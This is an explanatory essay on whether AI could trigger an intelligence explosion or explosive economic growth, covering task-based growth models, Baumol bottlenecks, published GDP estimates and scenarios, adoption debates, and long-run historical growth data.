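The objection that ideas get harder to find is sound but incomplete. The theory already includes this effect in AI research through the exponent β. An intelligence explosion fails only if ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds useful researchers.

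Skeptical philosophers object more broadly that sustained accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim that needs unusually strong evidence. They add that decades of exponential growth in hardware have brought only roughly linear gains in what computers can do. The demand for evidence is reasonable, and Chalmers's reply that a limited number of rounds would be enough does not meet it.

The point about linear gains is weaker, because it depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating of chess strength. But Ord points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale, and that the programs' odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right one. A believer in the explosion can also pick a scale on which progress looks dramatic. Ord's example is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system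 can complete at a given success rate. It could in principle rise to infinity just because a system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it remained poor at others.

The scale matters most if AI improves unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that AI needs to improve algorithms, which are the only ones the loop requires, from the broad ones that are useful elsewhere. AI can check its own work quickly when it optimises a program or proves a theorem, but it gets much less feedback when it manages a project or treats a patient. The economists think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones in the near term. They add that a narrow system might discover a method with wider uses, such as a way for models to keep learning after their release. Without such a discovery, AI could become far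 better at improving its own algorithms while most other work continued at much the same pace.

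## Theory: how much AI could raise economic growth

If only AI research sped up, national output might barely change. AI's effect on growth depends on how much of all work it can do, how much cheaper it makes that work, and how much people still need the work it can't do. World output now grows by about 3% a year. Economists often call growth explosive when it reaches 30% a year, which doubles output in under three years. Published estimates of AI's effect range from adding less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to causing explosive growth, although most start from much the same model.

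### Jobs as bundles of tasks

That model divides the economy's work into tasks. In an example from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a nurse draws blood, charts vital signs and orders supplies, among other tasks. AI might take over the charting and ordering, help her draft discharge instructions, and be useless for bathing a patient. Each task needs either labour or capital, which here includes machines, software and the chips that AI runs on. Automating a task means making capital able to do it in place of a person.

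The economist Joseph Zeira built a growth model on this idea in 1998. In its simplest form,

Y = A·K^α·L^(1 − α)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and α reflects the share of tasks that machines do. A is now the technology of the whole economy, not the capability of AI. If the number of workers is constant and A grows at a rate g, output grows at g plus α times the growth rate of capital. Because people invest a steady share of what they produce, capital grows as fast as output in the long run, so output grows at g/(1 − α). If g is 1% and machines do a third of the tasks, output grows by 1.5% a year. It would grow by 2% if machines did half the tasks, and by 10% if they did nine tenths.

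This fits history badly. Machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries, so growth and the share of income that goes to the owners of capital should both have kept rising. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) points out that both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century. One explanation is that people invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones. The paper explores another, which goes back to William Baumol.

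### Baumol's effect and the arithmetic of bottlenecks

Baumol observed in 1967 that when productivity rises quickly in some industries and slowly in others, the slow ones come to account for most costs. Suppose people spend half their working hours growing food and half caring for children and the sick, and always want food and care in the same proportion. Farming then becomes ten times as productive. What used to take 100 hours now takes 5 hours of farming and 50 of care, so care takes up 91% of the work and the same workforce can produce about 1.8 times as much. A second tenfold improvement, which makes farming a hundred times as productive as it was at the start, raises total output by only another 9%, to just under double its original level.

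In general, if tasks that take up a share s of working time become instantaneous and the rest are unchanged, output rises to at most 1/(1 − s) times its original level. Automating 50% of working time can double output, and automating 80% can multiply it by five. Reaching even this limit requires everyone who did the automated work to move to the remaining work and do it as well as the people already there, but many former accountants, for example, would not make good nurses.

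The rule also assumes that people need the two kinds of work in fixed proportions. In practice, a large amount of something cheap can partly replace something expensive. A hospital with unlimited free diagnosis might catch diseases earlier and need fewer hours of nursing for each patient who recovers. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how far people shift towards whatever has become relatively cheaper. It is 0 when proportions are fixed, and 1 when people shift just enough to keep each task's share of spending constant.

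*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets it at 0.5. In the simplest case, where labour is the only input and workers move freely, this changes the limit to 1/(1 − s)².

| Share of working time automated | Largest rise in output, fixed proportions | Largest rise in output, elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 25 times |
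| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |

At an elasticity of 1 or more, there is no limit. Korinek and his co-authors report that published estimates lie on both sides of 1 and give reasons for choosing a value below 1. So bottlenecks probably exist, but how much they would limit growth is quite uncertain.

The limit also doesn't determine how fast the economy can grow before reaching it. If AI automated 80% of working time within six years, output could rise fivefold even with fixed proportions. That would mean growth of about 31% a year, which would then fall back. Spread over 50 years, the same gain would add only about 3.3% a year. Baumol's effect is therefore a good argument against unlimited growth but a weaker one against a short explosion.

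### From steady growth to an explosion

Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy in which the elasticity is below 1 and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Machines eventually do nearly 100% of tasks, but growth settles at a steady rate similar to that of the twentieth century. Workers still receive about two thirds of all income, because automated goods become so cheap that people spend only a third of their money on them.

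But the only technical progress in this simulation is automation. In a second simulation, machines also get better at the tasks they already do, as tractors did, and automation proceeds just fast enough to keep capital's share of income constant. Growth then rises for 150 years, until the simulated automation stops. Which pattern occurs depends on how fast automation spreads relative to how fast capital accumulates, and the economists say they do not know enough to settle that.

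They apply the same model to research. If AI takes over some research tasks and then stops, the people doing the remaining tasks become the bottleneck. Technology reaches a higher level than it otherwise would have, but its long-run growth rate doesn't change. If AI instead keeps taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, the same number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so the growth rate is permanently higher, though growth still doesn't explode.

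With an elasticity below 1, an explosion requires machines to do every task. If machines do all production work and technology keeps improving, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at any date. If they also do all the research, output can reach a mathematical singularity, but again only if the difficulty of finding new ideas does not rise too quickly.

With an elasticity of exactly 1, partial automation can be enough. Let a be the share of production tasks that machines do, b the share of research tasks, and β the exponent that describes how ideas get harder to find. If output rises in proportion to technology, there is a singularity when

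b / ((1 − a)·β) > 1

With a, b and β all at one half, the left side is 2, so growth explodes even though people still do half of everything. In reality, half is probably not enough. For the US economy as a whole, Korinek and his co-authors use a value of 3.1 for β, from work by Nicholas Bloom and others. With that value, if machines did equal shares of production and research, they would need to do about 76% of each. Charles Jones has since noted that a step in the published proof is wrong, and he credits the economist Phil Trammell with a correct one, so the result stands. But it depends heavily on the elasticity. At any value below 1, the quarter of the work still done by people would hold back everything else.

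Even full automation might not cause explosive growth, because good discoveries may run out. Aghion and his co-authors write that AI could be a much better fisherman than any human researcher, but "it would not change what is in the pond". Physical laws also limit some essential processes. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have made modest gains and can never exceed the efficiency that thermodynamics allows. Economic growth did not speed up in response to the faster computers. A superintelligence that excelled at every cognitive task would still need physical work done, so its effect on output would depend mostly on whether it could find much better ways to do that work.

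Weak incentives could also limit growth. Suppose AI does the early stage of each invention and people must finish it. If new inventions arrive so fast that each one is obsolete almost immediately, nobody can earn back the cost of the human stage. Investment in that stage would then fall, and innovation could slow or stop. This seems a less serious obstacle than the physical ones, because governments already pay for research that companies do not find profitable.

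### Machines that build machines

Baumol's limit holds only if the slow tasks need something that people can't easily make more of, which today is mainly human labour. If AI could do every cognitive task and robots every physical one, including building more robots and chips, slow tasks would no longer have to limit growth. Robot nurses might never get faster, but factories could make twice as many of them. Twice as many machines of every kind would produce twice the output, as long as land, energy and raw materials did not run short.

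Growth would then depend on how quickly the stock of machines could reproduce itself. For an economy with fully automated production, Aghion and his co-authors calculate the growth rate as

g + s·A − δ

where g is again the rate of technical progress, s is now the share of output that people invest, A is the output that a dollar of capital yields in a year, and δ is the share of capital that wears out. Suppose that progress is 1% a year, people invest 20% of output, a dollar of capital yields 30 cents a year and 5% of capital wears out. Growth is then 1% + 6% − 5%, or 2%, much the same as in the United States without AI. If better technology doubled the yield to 60 cents, growth would be 8%, and at $1.20 it would be 20%.

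So robots that can do everything would bring fast growth only if they also produced a lot compared with what they cost. In this example, the yield would double in about 70 years with technical progress of 1% a year, and in about seven years with progress of 10%. An economy that invested half its output would grow at 11% from the start. The fastest scenarios therefore usually combine full automation with automated research and very high investment.

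In a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson used models of this kind to argue that growth of 30% a year was plausible this century. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine counterarguments in 2023. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but that high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted, mainly because of regulation, physical bottlenecks and uncertainty about the pace of automation. GATE, a model that Epoch AI published in 2025, adds an investment feedback loop in which spending on chips allows AI to do more tasks, raising output and funding more chips.

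Cunningham and colleagues note that later reviews of this work, one by Trammell and Anton Korinek and one by Charles Jones (2026), mostly set aside the difference between narrow and broad capabilities. That difference is important because AI that was superb at writing software but unable to run a building site would not meet the condition of doing every task. The models provide strong grounds for expecting growth to accelerate sharply if cheap machines could do everything, but almost no evidence about whether or when such machines will exist.

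### Where the low estimates come from

The low estimates cover about a decade in which AI does some tasks more cheaply. They often use a 1978 result by the economist Charles Hulten: for modest changes, the gain in total factor productivity from a technology is roughly the share of the economy it affects multiplied by the average cost saving in that share.

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* is the best-known example. He assumed that about 20% of US work is exposed to AI and expected firms to find it profitable to automate about 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of the economy. He put the average cost saving at about 14%, based on experiments with early language models. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.66% over the whole decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. He thought this was probably too high because the experiments covered tasks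 that are easy to learn, so he lowered the figure to about 0.5%.

Other official and academic estimates are higher but still far from explosive. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that AI would add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to economic growth. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that it would add 0.4 to 1.2 points a year to productivity growth. Over a decade, the IMF's range would leave output about 1% to 8% higher, and the OECD's would leave productivity about 4% to 13% higher.

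Acemoglu's arithmetic is sound, and anyone who argues for a higher estimate has to say which input should change. The obvious inputs to revise are the share of work that AI can do and the saving on that work, since both were estimated from the technology of a few years ago and AI has improved a lot since. His method also leaves little room for AI to speed up research or create new products. His estimate is therefore more useful as a calculation for one generation of tools than as an upper limit on what AI could do by the 2030s.

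### Anthropic's extreme scenario

The highest official-looking figure in the 2026 debate came from Clark's lecture in Bangkok, where he cited a "singularity-esque" scenario in which US output rises from $30.77 trillion to roughly $44 trillion by 2030, "in just four years" (Asianet Newsable, 2026). The scenario comes from Korinek and his co-authors, who published it through Anthropic's own research institute. Anthropic gives the figure as $44.4 trillion at 2025 prices, so it is adjusted for inflation.

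Output would have to grow a little over 9% a year to go from $30.77 trillion to $44 trillion in four years. The technical report instead compares the start of 2030 with mid-2026 and puts output 40% higher, which is about 10% growth a year. Growth accelerates to 15.4% in the last twelve months. That final rate is far higher than the US has ever experienced in peacetime, but only about half the usual threshold for explosive growth.

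The economists built three scenarios, which differ mainly in how much AI can do and how widely people use it.

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
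| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth in the final year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| US output at 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |

Without AI, output would be about $33.5 trillion, so AI accounts for roughly $11 trillion of the extreme figure. The modest scenario is slightly above Acemoglu's estimate, and the substantial one resembles forecasts banks and consultancies made in 2023.

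Hulten's rule shows how the same method produces such different answers. In the substantial scenario, AI does 12% of human work (30% times 40%). Labour accounts for 60% of costs, and the saving is 0.45 on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying 0.6, 0.12 and 0.45 gives a productivity gain of about 3%. Output rises by more, 8.3%, because AI also makes investment more attractive and the stock of capital ends up almost 14% larger.

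In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of human work, or 18% of the economy by cost, and cuts the cost of that work by 55%. Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect 4.6% of the economy and cut costs there by 14%. The scenario's figures are each about four times as high as his, which explains most of the gap between its productivity gain of 13.4% by 2030 and his of 0.66% over ten years. The disagreement is largely about what AI will be able to do and how fast firms will use it, and much less about how economies work.

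The projected gain depends on how easily the economy can add capital, an assumption that people rarely mention. In the extreme scenario, output is only 21% higher than without AI if chips, data centres and power are hard to expand, but 43% higher if investors can supply unlimited capital at the present rate of return.

Baumol's effect is clear in wages. The model leaves out advances in robotics, so physical work stays scarce, and pay outside office and professional jobs is 34% higher than it would be without AI. In office and professional jobs, pay is 11.5% lower and unemployment reaches 17.9%. Workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%, so their total income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, and nearly all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

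The scenario is also an imperfect fit for Clark's argument. He used it in a lecture about AI accelerating science, but hardly any of its growth comes from faster discovery. By 2030 the economy's stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. Research budgets grow with output, but physical experiments still limit research, and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. The economists assume the rapid improvement of AI, including any recursive self-improvement, rather than modeling it. They say their model cannot produce a singularity and that its estimate of AI's effect on innovation is probably a lower bound. According to Anthropic, more than one outside reviewer made a similar criticism.

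Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the three scenarios and say that current data rule none of them out. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one already understated what the data show. The median forecast in a survey by Tetlock and others (2026) was growth of 2.5% a year, close to the modest scenario.

Clark has been more cautious than his headline figure suggests. In an earlier interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, he predicted growth of 3% to 5% a year and rejected the 20% to 30% that some enthusiasts expected, partly because the physical world is slow to change. In September, Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) placed him between the modest and extreme scenarios. He expected the technology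 to keep improving very fast, but thought getting people and firms to use it would be harder.

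## Theory: whether mass adoption has to come first

Clark expected people and firms to take up AI more slowly than laboratories improve it. A stronger claim is that no singularity can occur until society accepts AI and buys it on a mass market. This could mean that AI progress itself depends on adoption, because laboratories need customers to pay for their research. It could also mean that economic effects depend on adoption, because a system nobody uses adds nothing to output, or that effects on ordinary life do, such as whether people keep their jobs or can trust their bank's computers. The economic claim is nearly a truism, and people argue mainly about how long adoption takes. Only the claim about AI progress could rule out an intelligence explosion, and the case for it is weaker.

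### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet, general-purpose technologies that most industries use and build further inventions on. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because every advance has to pass through four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product. In the adoption stage, a person, team or firm decides to use the product. In the diffusion stage, adoption spreads through society, which may require new ways of organising work, new norms and new laws.

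Safety slows the later stages most. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as assessing criminal risk or setting insurance terms. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so some of its apparent accuracy came from cases doctors had already begun to treat.

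Learning from real use takes time as well. Within hours, the program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving, which provides data for better software. That took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each one, and privacy rules limit how much organisations can share.

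Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. In their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because AI can't remove external bottlenecks by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

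The concession matters because AI research might shorten some bottlenecks but not others. A better designer can't speed up a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. But self-driving cars took decades partly because their software needed so much driving to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues noted that AI research might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would reduce the time needed on the road. The history of self-driving cars is therefore good evidence about systems that learn slowly, but weaker evidence about systems that AI might help design.

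Another criticism, made in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, is that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this would not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. A slow start is indeed compatible with both views, since explosive growth looks much like ordinary growth in its early stages.

The *Guide* separates deployment, which makes a product available, from diffusion, which requires people to use it and change how they work. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight. Yet almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. Use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5, released in August 2025, began to select the model automatically. Availability is therefore a poor measure of adoption, though a developer can sometimes remove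 a barrier to adoption with one change to a product.

### Whether laboratories need customers

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, describes a different route. According to *Lab vs. Life*, a comparison of the two, superintelligence in *AI 2027* emerges in relative isolation in a research laboratory, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to come from repeated exchange between research and real-world use. Eth and Davidson's 2025 analysis of a software intelligence explosion also concerns a feedback loop that could run inside a few companies, on the chips they already have, without any hospital, school or paying customer taking part.

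Adoption still matters inside the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. People might still do the work because of regulation or slow adoption. For instance, researchers may distrust an AI's results or insist on reading all its code. But a company that builds AI can change its own habits much more easily than a whole economy can, and competition gives it a strong reason to do so quickly.

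The loop also requires only narrow ability. For broad ability to accelerate too, a further condition has to hold, which Cunningham and colleagues express as an extra term measuring how the effect of efficiency on broad ability changes as efficiency rises. In the earlier invented example, the feedback loops added up to 1.1, enough for algorithms to keep accelerating. If the elasticity of broad ability to efficiency fell by 0.2% with every 1% gain in efficiency, the total for broad ability would be 1.1 − 0.2, or 0.9. Algorithms would improve ever faster, while the abilities that a hospital or a building firm would pay for would grow at a slowing rate.

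A laboratory in that position might have little to sell, which would be a problem if it needed the revenue. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the economic feedback loop, in which revenue pays for more chips, can run through a single AI firm. They think this is already happening and could speed up AI progress without much effect on the national economy.

Their larger model shows how much revenue could contribute. In the weaker version of the earlier example, AI is half as useful to researchers and the loops add up to only 0.7. Under their formula, progress would still accelerate by itself if each 1% gain in capability increased the money for chips by more than 0.15%. This assumes that 1% more computing power for training raises capability as much as a 1% gain in efficiency, and that 1% more computing power for research speeds up discovery by 0.3%. Revenue from the market could therefore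 push a weak loop over the threshold, though a laboratory whose loop was already strong enough would not need that revenue.

Investors, rather than current customers, finance most of what the laboratories spend, because they expect revenue later. AI progress can therefore run well ahead of mass adoption as long as investors believe adoption will come.

But they can't pay for unlimited growth. A laboratory that spent $100 billion this year and tripled its spending every year would be spending more than today's entire US output within six years. Basil Halperin, one of the economists, calls this running out of GDP. Investors would demand evidence of revenue long before then. Cunningham and colleagues add that if progress still depends on more computing power, even small delays in selling models will slow it down. So an explosion would eventually need a mass market or a government willing to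 pay, unless it could run on existing chips. The dispute therefore depends on whether better algorithms can keep raising capability without more computing power, which present evidence does not settle.

Laboratories may also need experience from real use of their systems. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss two ways this could slow progress. A system can learn from real-world failures only after they happen, so its developers must wait for data. People may also be reluctant to act as test subjects while the developers fix its faults. Both are serious obstacles for an AI that books travel or drives a car, but less serious for one that does AI research. An automated researcher doesn't need customers to measure whether a program runs faster. Testing a new model architecture is more expensive because it may require training a large model, but that takes chips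 rather than users.

AI progress in general therefore does not require mass adoption. Adoption could still be the cheapest source of funding and, for some broad abilities, the only good source of experience.

### How the speed of adoption affects growth

Economic effects do require adoption, and the same technology can produce very different growth rates depending on how fast it spreads. Suppose that workers who use AI produce five times as much as workers who don't. If those without AI each produce 1 unit and a is the adopting share, average output is

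1 + 4a

Average output rises from 1.4 at 10% adoption to 4.6 at 90%, about 3.3 times as much. The growth rate depends on how many years the rise takes.

| Years for adoption to rise from 10% to 90% | Average growth from adoption alone |
|---|---|
| 3 | 49% a year |
| 5 | 27% a year |
| 10 | 12.6% a year |
| 20 | 6.1% a year |
| 30 | 4.0% a year |

Growth would reach 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, only if the rise took about four and a half years. Even the slowest case would be remarkable for one technology, but few people would call it a singularity. Growth can also vary within each period. If adoption rose by eight percentage points every year for ten years, output would grow by 23% in the first year but only 7% in the last, because the same absolute gain would be smaller relative to existing output.

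Once everyone had adopted AI, output would be five times its original level and this source of growth would end. Explosive growth could continue only if the factor of five kept rising. In principle, very capable AI could make up for low adoption. If only 10% of workers used AI but each produced a hundred times as much, average output would be 10.9 times its original level, more than twice what universal adoption at a factor of five would give. But this assumes that people want almost unlimited amounts of whatever the adopters make. If the adopters wrote software and everyone else built houses and cared for the sick, Baumol's effect would make the real gain much smaller.

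That is one reason to expect the largest gains to come from using AI in many kinds of work. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue for this in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They oppose the popular view that AI will affect the economy mainly by automating research and development, and they name Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, among those who have expressed it. Part of their evidence, according to a summary in *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, is that research and development has accounted for only about a fifth of past growth in labour productivity.

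Erdil and Barnett also think that research is harder to automate than it looks. Besides reasoning, most of a researcher's tasks require acting independently, working with images as well as text, and staying coherent over a long project. An AI that could do all this could do most other jobs as well, and those jobs are worth much more in total than research.

This argument is good on where most of the economic value lies, but weaker on the order of events. An AI capable of both research and accounting might take over the research in AI laboratories years before most accounting firms changed how they worked. The historical share also comes from a period when only people did research. If AI multiplied the number of effective researchers a thousandfold, research might contribute much more than a fifth, unless ideas became harder to find just as quickly.

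Competition is one force that could make AI adoption faster than it was for earlier technologies, because it can spread AI even among people who dislike it. If a firm's workers produce five times as much with AI, the firm can cut its prices until its rivals adopt AI too or go out of business. Customers who distrust AI may still buy the cheaper product. Governments that fear a rival's weapons are under similar pressure to adopt it.

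Competition does little to drive adoption where the user has no rival or where many parties have to agree on a change. The *Guide* cites air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite obvious drawbacks. It also warns that competition can spread AI without making society much better off, and gives legal services and scientific research as examples. If both sides in a lawsuit can file ten times as many documents, neither gains an advantage and the court has more to read.

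The other is that AI might behave more like a worker than a machine. Factory owners had to redesign their factories before electric motors paid off, but an AI agent could take over a role that a firm had designed for a person if it could follow written instructions, use the firm's existing software and ask a colleague for help. Firms already know how to train recruits, and developers might be able to copy what one agent had learned to many others.

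Narayanan and Kapoor's points about unwritten knowledge, privacy and safety also apply here. Another of their points is that capability differs from reliability, since a system that can do a task once may fail too often for anyone to depend on it. These are strong reasons to doubt that present systems can simply be hired like staff, especially as they do not retain what they learn on the job. The reasons would lose much of their force if developers made systems reliable and able to retain what they learn. Human recruits also arrive without a firm's unwritten knowledge, and most become useful within months rather than decades.

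### Ford's argument that automation would destroy demand

The software entrepreneur Martin Ford worried that too much adoption would keep a singularity from ever happening. In *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), he argued that machines able to do most routine jobs will arrive before the machines a singularity would require, because they are easier to build. The earlier machines would cause mass unemployment, and people without wages would buy less. Firms would then have too few customers to justify investing in more advanced technology.

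Wages are only one source of demand, however. Suppose a country's income is 100, of which workers receive 60 and the owners of capital 40. Workers spend 95% of their income on consumption and owners spend half of theirs, so together they buy 77. Investment and government purchases account for the other 23. Now suppose automation halves wages but leaves output at 100. Workers receive 30 and owners 70, and together they consume 63.5. Investment and government purchases still account for 23, so firms can't sell the remaining 13.5 unless someone buys more.

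Investors could do so for a time. Data centres, power stations and chip factories all count towards demand, and firms will build them as long as they expect a return. Ford's defenders can reply that a factory pays off only if someone eventually buys what it makes. This is a strong objection if the factory makes cheap goods for wage earners, but the owners of capital now have an income of 70 and could spend more of it on themselves, on medical research or on further machines. Production would then shift towards what they wanted. The result might be extremely unequal, but inequality alone would not stop AI development.

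Governments could also tax the owners and pay the money to people who had lost wages. In the example, each unit transferred raises consumption by 0.45, because workers spend 0.95 of it and owners would have spent 0.5. A transfer of 30 would therefore close the gap. A smaller transfer would be enough if investment also rose.

Ford's argument is more convincing as a warning about timing. Wages might fall faster than investment rose or governments acted, which could cause a deep recession. Because AI laboratories depend heavily on investors' expectations, a financial crash could cut their budgets quickly, even if their technology was working well. That might delay progress by years but would not stop it permanently, since the chips and algorithms would still exist when spending recovered.

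His order of events is also uncertain. Narrow AI might automate AI research before broad AI automates most routine jobs, and the loop inside the laboratories could then start while most people still earn wages. Widespread displacement also does not necessarily reduce workers' total earnings. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, higher pay for physical work roughly makes up for what office workers lose.

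### Effects on people who never adopt AI

Many of AI's benefits to ordinary life depend on adoption. A better method of diagnosis won't help patients if no hospital uses it. But harm can spread without widespread adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026 that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them that AI would affect employment slowly but thought its risks justified extraordinary government action.

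Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the danger from a new capability depends on whether it helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can withstand an attack. They therefore want governments to invest in stronger defences. But most defenders are organisations, and slow adoption can leave them exposed. A criminal might use a new model on the day it is released, while a hospital has to approve the purchase, test the software and train its staff. The delays that make sudden mass unemployment less likely could therefore make attacks more harmful.

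AI could also affect ordinary people without being sold to anyone. Cunningham and colleagues ask what would happen if a company such as Anthropic, or the US government, had far more capable AI than everyone else. A government might use such a system to break codes or design weapons, which could change the lives of people in other countries before any household or firm had bought the system.

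## The historical record of growth and of technology adoption

People who expect a singularity point out that economic growth has sped up enormously over the last ten thousand years, as it would if progress made further progress faster. People who doubt it reply that growth in rich countries has slowed since about 1970, and that steam engines and electric motors took decades to change much. Both are right about the facts but disagree about which period is the better guide to AI.

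### Growth over ten thousand years

David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) combines estimates of population and income per person into a series for world output that goes back to 1 million BCE. The averages below are calculated from his figures, which are adjusted for inflation.

| Period | Growth of world output per year | Time to double |
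|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.04% | 1,800 years |
| 1 to 1500 | 0.08% | 830 years |
| 1500 to 1820 | 0.3% | 220 years |
| 1820 to 1913 | 1.4% | 49 years |
| 1913 to 1950 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1950 to 1973 | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1973 to 2000 | 3.1% | 22 years |
| 2000 to 2019 | 3.7% | 19 years |

Economic output grew fastest in the 1950s and 1960s, when it doubled more than a hundred times as fast as it had before the year 1. Growth has been slower in the half century since.

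A common explanation for the long acceleration is that more people have more ideas. Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built this into a simple model. An invention costs the same to make however many people go on to use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large therefore improves its technology twice as fast. Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer also assumed that better technology leads to more people rather than richer ones. Together these assumptions give

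population growth rate = g·P/(1 − α)

Here P is population, g is the rate at which each person adds to technology, and α is the percentage by which output rises when 1% more people work the same land. If α is two thirds, technology that is 1% better can support 3% more people. Doubling the population doubles its growth rate, so the population grows faster than exponentially.

The model roughly fits most of history. According to Kremer's figures, population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from then until 1600. He got similar results from three other sets of population estimates. Disasters such as the Black Death and the Mongol conquests pushed growth below the trend for a time.

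He also found a natural experiment. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed, in order of land area, by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If technology had nothing to do with population, the chance of all five ranking in this order would be 1 in 120. The ranking is suggestive, but the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available to domesticate, so size may not have been the only cause.

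The relationship broke down in the twentieth century. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two of his students fitted a similar equation to 24 population estimates covering two thousand years, and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), their curve was more accurate than many professional projections in the 1970s and 1980s, but the real population fell below it from about 1993. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to Open Philanthropy, and the rate has since halved. Kremer's explanation is that people had fewer children once they became rich enough, so extra output no longer produced extra inventors.

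Davidson argued in a 2021 report on explosive growth that AI could restore this link, because a company with more money can run more copies of an AI researcher, regardless of how many children people have. History gives this argument some support, since growth accelerated while the number of inventors rose with output. But it doesn't show whether AI systems will be good enough inventors to replace the missing people.

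### Projecting the curve

Roodman turned the same feedback into a statistical model of world output. At its core is the equation for faster-than-exponential growth, written here as

growth rate = s·Y^B

where Y is world output, s sets the pace and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. He added depreciation and random shocks, so that the model produces a range of possible histories instead of a single curve. An epidemic might, for example, delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. Using data since 10,000 BCE, he estimated B at 0.55, which means that the growth rate rises by about 46% each time output doubles.

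His model reproduces the past fairly well, with most observations lying between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. When he ran it forward from 2019, the median year in which output became infinite was 2047. Other choices of data gave medians from 2041 to 2060. He calculated a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that output would never explode, but this assumes that the equation will continue to hold, which is the point in dispute.

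Recent growth counts against the projected explosion. Without shocks, the equation implies that an explosion in 2047 would require growth of about 6.5% in 2019 and nearly 9% in 2026. Actual growth is roughly half the first figure and a third of the second. Roodman found that output had fallen steadily further below his model's predictions since 1960, after running above them during the Industrial Revolution. The projected date has also moved later as data were added. The model's median explosion date is 2031 using data through 2000, and 2047 using data through 2019.

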